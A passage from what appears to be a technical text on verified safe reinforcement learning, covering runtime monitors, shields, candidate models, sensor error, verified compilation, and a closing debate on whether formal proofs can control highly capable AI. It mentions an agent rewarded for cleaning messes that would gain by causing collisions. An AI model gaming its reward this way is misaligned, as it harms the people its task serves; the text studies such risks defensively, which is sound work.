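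The verifier has to analyse B, π and f together, so the systems are small. If f is itself a ReLU network, the condition is an ordinary question about one larger ReLU network. A Lyapunov benchmark in the 2025 competition uses this approach for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and 275 parameters. The proof then applies to the network that approximates the drone's dynamics, so that network's error needs a separate bound. Another benchmark, with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, contains neural certificates for control systems with two to six variables.

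In continuous time, the condition on the motion is nonlinear because it contains the product of B's gradient and the differential equations. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that verification of such certificates had not gone beyond linear controllers with a single layer, and that comparable methods for unlimited time had reached only about 30 units. Their own largest networks had 270 units. They suggested using Mosaic to check continuous-time certificates because it accepts nonlinear conditions, but they had not yet tried it.

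## What happens when the model is wrong?

All the proofs so far are about a model. If the car's brakes are weaker than those in the model, a proof about a filter or the network itself no longer applies to the car. A model monitor can detect the mismatch, but the controller still has to act. Researchers have tried letting it act freely, preparing several models in advance, and leaving parts of the model unspecified and estimating them while the machine runs.

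### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer call their method for a single model Justified Speculative Control. It works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds one rule to each step:

    if the model monitor accepts the last transition:
        choose among the actions that the controller monitor permits
    otherwise:
        choose among all actions

The second branch is the speculative one. ModelPlex would switch to a fail-safe action here, but that action is also proved safe only in the model. Fulton and Platzer therefore let the agent try any action, in the hope that it learns to return to familiar conditions. This is questionable for a car on ice, where braking is probably still better than the output of a half-trained policy.

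The safety theorem assumes that the model is accurate, meaning that whenever the controller takes an action that ctrl allows, the real environment responds in a way that the plant allows. Under this assumption, every state the agent visits is safe, even during training. The proof is the usual induction with the loop invariant. The guarantee also holds for the finished policy if the engineer supplies a fallback action known to be safe.

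The theorem also requires a model monitor that raises no false alarms. After a false alarm, the rule allows all actions, including those that cause a crash, whereas in ModelPlex a false alarm only reduces efficiency somewhat. A monitor built from differential invariants avoids the problem.

### Cruise control with and without errors

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a car that follows another car. The following car can close the gap, widen it or keep its relative speed. They trained a table of action values by Q-learning, with and without the monitors, then ran each policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In some runs, the environment deviated from the model by moving the cars 2 units closer together with 5% probability.

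| Environment | Training steps | Method | Crash | Fall behind | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | with monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| As modelled | 1,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | with monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With errors | 100,000 | with monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
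| With errors | 100,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash in the modelled environment and nearly every crash in the other, but they did not produce a good driver. Fulton and Platzer write that their method falls behind less often than Q-learning, but by their own counts it falls behind more often. After 100,000 training steps, the share of ideal behaviour among starting states that did not end in a crash was about the same with monitors (3.7%) as without (3.1%). Both policies were probably undertrained. If a training step is a single action, 100,000 steps visit each state-action pair fewer than three times on average.

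In a final experiment, the agent received a reward for getting closer to the modelled states whenever it was speculating. This required converting the monitor's yes-or-no output into a distance. At perturbation levels of 5%, 25% and 50%, the number of crashing states fell from 3 to 2, from 18 to 16 and from 41 to 34. These reductions are encouraging but tiny compared with the number of starting states.

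### Several candidate models

A designer often knows roughly how a model might be wrong. Model update learning, a method from *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, uses this knowledge. It starts with several candidate models and discards those that the measurements refute.

Suppose a car's brakes might deliver 3, 4 or 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car would need 66.7, 50 or 40 metres to stop, so at first it must allow 66.7 metres. If its speed drops to 19.5 metres per second after a tenth of a second of braking, only the model with 5 metres per second squared fits, and the car can then allow 40 metres instead.

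The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate. If the brakes deliver 4.5, exact monitors will rule out all three. In the published algorithm, an action is available if every remaining model permits it. Once no models remain, every action meets this condition, so the agent may do anything. An implementation should raise an alarm when no models remain.

Programs can generate candidate models by changing an existing model and its proof together. One such program adds a disturbance to the differential equations and tightens the controller's tests to account for it. Another replaces a worst-case bound with a closer approximation.

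Waiting for observations to rule out wrong models can take a long time, so an active version of the method deliberately picks informative actions. If every wrong model can be ruled out by some safe action in every state, and the agent takes such actions often enough, the probability that a wrong model remains tends to zero. It isn't enough for such actions to exist only at the start. Suppose the agent can set x to 0 or 1 once, at the start, and the candidates are x' = 0, x' = 5 and x' = x. Setting x to 0 is informative, because it separates x' = 5 from the other two. But x then stays at 0 forever under both of those, so the agent can never tell them apart.

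The main experiment was again cruise control, with an unknown factor that strengthened or weakened the car's acceleration and changed only between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps, model update learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control, and it earned more reward. The test suited model update learning because its candidate models already included this kind of error.

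In a second simulation, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. After the first task, the method restored all the candidate models, because a model ruled out at the intersection might still be right for the crosswalk.

### Measuring what the model leaves open

A finite list of candidates only crudely represents a quantity that can take any value. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* instead keeps the unknown quantity in the model as a symbol and proves safety for any valid bound on it. While the machine runs, an inference module tightens the bound, which lets the shield permit more actions.

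One example is a train on a track whose slope is unknown. The train travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but a downhill slope can reduce this deceleration by up to 0.5. In the worst case it needs 400 metres to stop. Suppose measurements show that the slope reduces the deceleration by at most 0.1 at the train's current position, and that this reduction can grow by at most 0.0005 per metre. Over 400 metres it rises to at most 0.3, so the train decelerates at 0.7 or more and stops within 286 metres.

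The measurements are noisy, so a bound on the slope holds only with some probability. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, a bound from one reading needs a margin of 0.475 to be wrong at most once in a million times. Averaging 25 readings shrinks the margin to 0.095. But readings from further back are less informative about the slope at the current position, so the best number to average depends on how uneven the track is and how noisy the sensor is, and a learned policy chooses that number.

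The agent also has a safety budget, the total probability of failure the engineer will tolerate. Each new statistical bound uses part of it. When the budget is used up, the agent keeps its existing bounds. The main theorem states that a run with budget ε is safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε.

This arithmetic would fail if the agent could take ten readings and keep the most favourable one. The policy that selects readings therefore has access only to where and when the agent took them, not to their values. It also must not reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because the reading's value might have influenced where the machine went next.

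The table shows averages over three training runs. The fixed shield uses the same proof without the inference module.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a known type of hill | 110.7 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, uneven tracks, precise sensor | 102.7 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train, smooth tracks, noisy sensor | 94.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
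| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. The robot can see the bridge only when it is nearby and its lamp is on. It never learned to cross with the fixed shield, but with the other it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank. The aircraft learned to work out whether the intruder was also following collision avoidance advice, in which case a gentler manoeuvre was enough.

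Shielding added less than 15% to the training time. Of the 32 statements the designers had to prove, 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced KeYmaera X user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

The permitted crash risk for the aircraft was one in ten million per episode. Training took at least 10,000 episodes, so the permitted risk adds up to at least one in a thousand. Three runs without a crash are consistent with this, but three runs are too few to detect a risk several times larger.

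The guarantee also depends on the statistical assumptions. If the slope sensor always reads 0.2 too low, the margin for a single reading, 0.475, would usually absorb the error, but the margin for 25 readings would not. Averaging reduces random noise but not a constant error, so the shield applies a smaller margin to a value that is still about 0.2 too low.

### Learning from images

In these experiments, the shield received positions and speeds directly from the simulator or through a simple noise model. A car with a camera has to extract them from images. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hunt, Fulton and colleagues trained an object detector to do this before the reinforcement learning began. They composed artificial training images from only one picture of each relevant object and one background.

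The controller monitor uses the detected positions, while the learning algorithm receives the whole image, so the detector only has to recognise objects that matter for safety. If the monitor rejects an action, the program picks a permitted one at random.

The safety theorem assumes that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one. It also assumes that the models of the environment and the agent are correct, and that a safe action is always available. For a vehicle that must stop before an obstacle, the monitor subtracts a margin ε from the measured distance d:

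    2B(d − ε)  >  v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

Apart from the margin, this is the familiar condition for accelerating at rate a with reaction time T. A margin of 1 metre increases the free road the car needs from 43.2 metres to 44.2.

Hunt and colleagues compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in four simple environments. The numbers are medians over at least four runs.

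| Environment | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Reward, PPO alone | Reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal between obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up messes between obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns a reward for cleaning them up. An agent that only maximises reward therefore has a reason to cause accidents. The monitor blocks these collisions whatever the reward is.

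The bound on the detector's error, one of the assumptions that Hunt and colleagues call mild, is mild for a few flat shapes on a fixed background but not for a road. The formula allows for an object misplaced by up to ε, but no margin in it compensates for a pedestrian the detector misses in fog. The method also has no model monitor, so the agent gets no warning when the physics deviates from the model.

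The assumption about the environment is also stricter than it looks, because it concerns detected positions. If a stationary obstacle is detected at 10 metres in one image and at 10.1 metres in the next, the change in its detected position violates a model that assumes the obstacle is stationary. The model has to represent the measured and true positions separately.

### Checking a model with inexact sensors

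In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) assume that each measurement is within Δ of the true value. The controller must then choose actions that are safe for every true value in this range. The monitor checks whether, under the model, some true value near the first measurement could have led to some true value near the second. If the controller meets its requirement and the monitor accepts, the loop invariant holds for the true state, even though that state is not known exactly.

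A monitor that compares only consecutive measurements can miss a slow drift. Suppose an aircraft should fly at constant speed, the sensor error is at most Δ = 0.1, and the sensor reports 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Consecutive readings differ by less than 0.2, so sensor error could explain each pair, but it cannot explain all three readings together. The first reading puts the true speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second narrows this to between 0.55 and 0.60, but the third requires a speed of at least 0.70.

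Mitsch and Platzer show that the error such a pairwise monitor tolerates can grow to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps. Their improved monitor carries the narrowed range from one step to the next and needs to store only two numbers to do so. This also works when the speed changes, because the model predicts how far the range must move.

Actuators are also inexact. A car may accelerate less than commanded because its wheels slip, and the slip cannot be measured. The monitor therefore checks whether any slip within the permitted limits could explain the observed speed.

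Quantifier elimination has to remove the "there exists" from these questions before the machine starts. In the process, the monitor for the water tank with an inexact sensor grew from 35 to 100 operators, and the monitor for a ground robot grew from 513 to 10,980.

### Between two measurements

Even with perfect sensors, a model monitor can miss what happens between readings. For example, a 10-litre tank might contain 7 litres at one reading and 9 litres two seconds later. The monitor accepts this change because it fits a steady inflow of 1 litre per second. But it also fits an inflow of 4 litres per second for one second followed by an outflow of 2 litres per second for the next, which would have raised the level to 11 litres, above the tank's capacity.

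No monitor can rule this out from the two measurements alone. Measuring more often shortens the time between measurements, but a surge of unlimited size could still occur in that time. Mitsch and Platzer therefore assume a limit on how far the real machine can deviate from the model. If the true flow differs from the commanded flow by at most 0.1, the tank cannot have held more than 9.2 litres during those two seconds.

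A prediction monitor applies this limit before the command takes effect. It checks that the controller's decision is allowed, and that the invariant will hold for every motion within the limit until the next decision:

    ⟨ctrl⟩ (x = x⁺  ∧  [plant with deviation up to δ] J)

For the tank, this gives the same inflow limit as building the tolerance δ into the model, (m − x)/ε − δ.

The model monitor and the prediction monitor complement each other. If the prediction monitor approved the last command and the deviation stayed within δ, the tank is still safe when the model monitor detects the deviation, and the fallback can take over. For larger deviations, Mitsch and Platzer promise only that the fallback will start as early as possible.

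The value of δ has to come from tests or engineering knowledge, and setting it high restricts what the controller can do. With δ = 1.5, the controller is not allowed to add any water at 7 litres. Some failures, such as a burst pipe, have no useful limit.

### From real numbers to machine code

A monitor can also fail because of an error in its code. In the experiments with model update learning, the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could have introduced such errors. VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, replaces such manual steps with proofs.

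KeYmaera X first proves the model safe and derives the monitor as a formula about real numbers. A second proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, rechecks the proof to catch any error caused by a bug in KeYmaera X. VeriPhy then replaces the real numbers with interval arithmetic on machine numbers. Another proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that whenever the interval version returns "true", the original formula is true. Finally, CakeML, a compiler proved correct in a third system, HOL4, produces the machine code.

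A comparison of two intervals can return "true", "false" or, if they overlap, "unknown". Suppose the car needs 43.224 metres to accelerate safely. The program's bounds are 43.22 and 43.23 metres for this distance, and 43.225 and 43.235 metres for the free distance. These intervals overlap, so the result is "unknown" and the car brakes, although it could probably have accelerated.

Bohrer and colleagues ran the result on an ordinary small robot. The remaining assumptions are mostly about things outside the software: that the sensors work within their limits, the processor executes its instructions correctly, and the motors respond as modeled.

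### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from cars and tanks to very capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a programme with three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. A dL proof has the same structure, with the plant as a very small world model. Tegmark and Omohundro had gone further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only dependable way to control an AI more intelligent than people.

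Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach. The laws of physics may be well known, but predictions also require the starting conditions, and useful models of complicated systems are rough approximations that hold for short periods. The dangers that worry people most are the hardest to model. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything harmful would require a model of what any DNA sequence does in a human body.

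Supporters answer that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is conservative. Work on hybrid systems supports this for simple machines. The model with v' ≤ 0 covers every kind of drag without describing any, and the adaptive train shield needs only a limit on how fast the slope changes. The argument is weaker for biology or human society, where a model loose enough to include everything that might happen would probably allow a disaster after almost any action, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them.

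Another approach is to work with many world models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derive bounds on the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. The agent considers all theories that remain plausible given the data and errs on the side of caution. This resembles model update learning, but with probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgments, and it also assumes that the correct theory is among the candidates.

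Dickson also doubted that proofs of the necessary difficulty would arrive soon. That objection is now much weaker. Kabra and colleagues reported that by 2026 GPT-5 was taking under an hour to write KeYmaera X proofs that had taken an expert days. But the proofs were about models that people had supplied. A faster prover makes it easier to verify a detailed model, or many alternative ones, but it doesn't show that any of them is right.

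The disagreement is therefore mainly about which other systems meet the conditions that hold for a tank or a train. In those two cases, engineers can name and measure the few quantities that matter, limit the deviation and fall back on a closed valve or a brake. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities for an AI that writes software, advises governments or designs molecules. Switching it off may stop further actions but does not undo the effects of advice people have already followed. Supporters can reasonably start with narrow applications such as power grids or medical devices, where such a list is at least conceivable. There is still no world model to support the claim that the same method will control a general-purpose AI.
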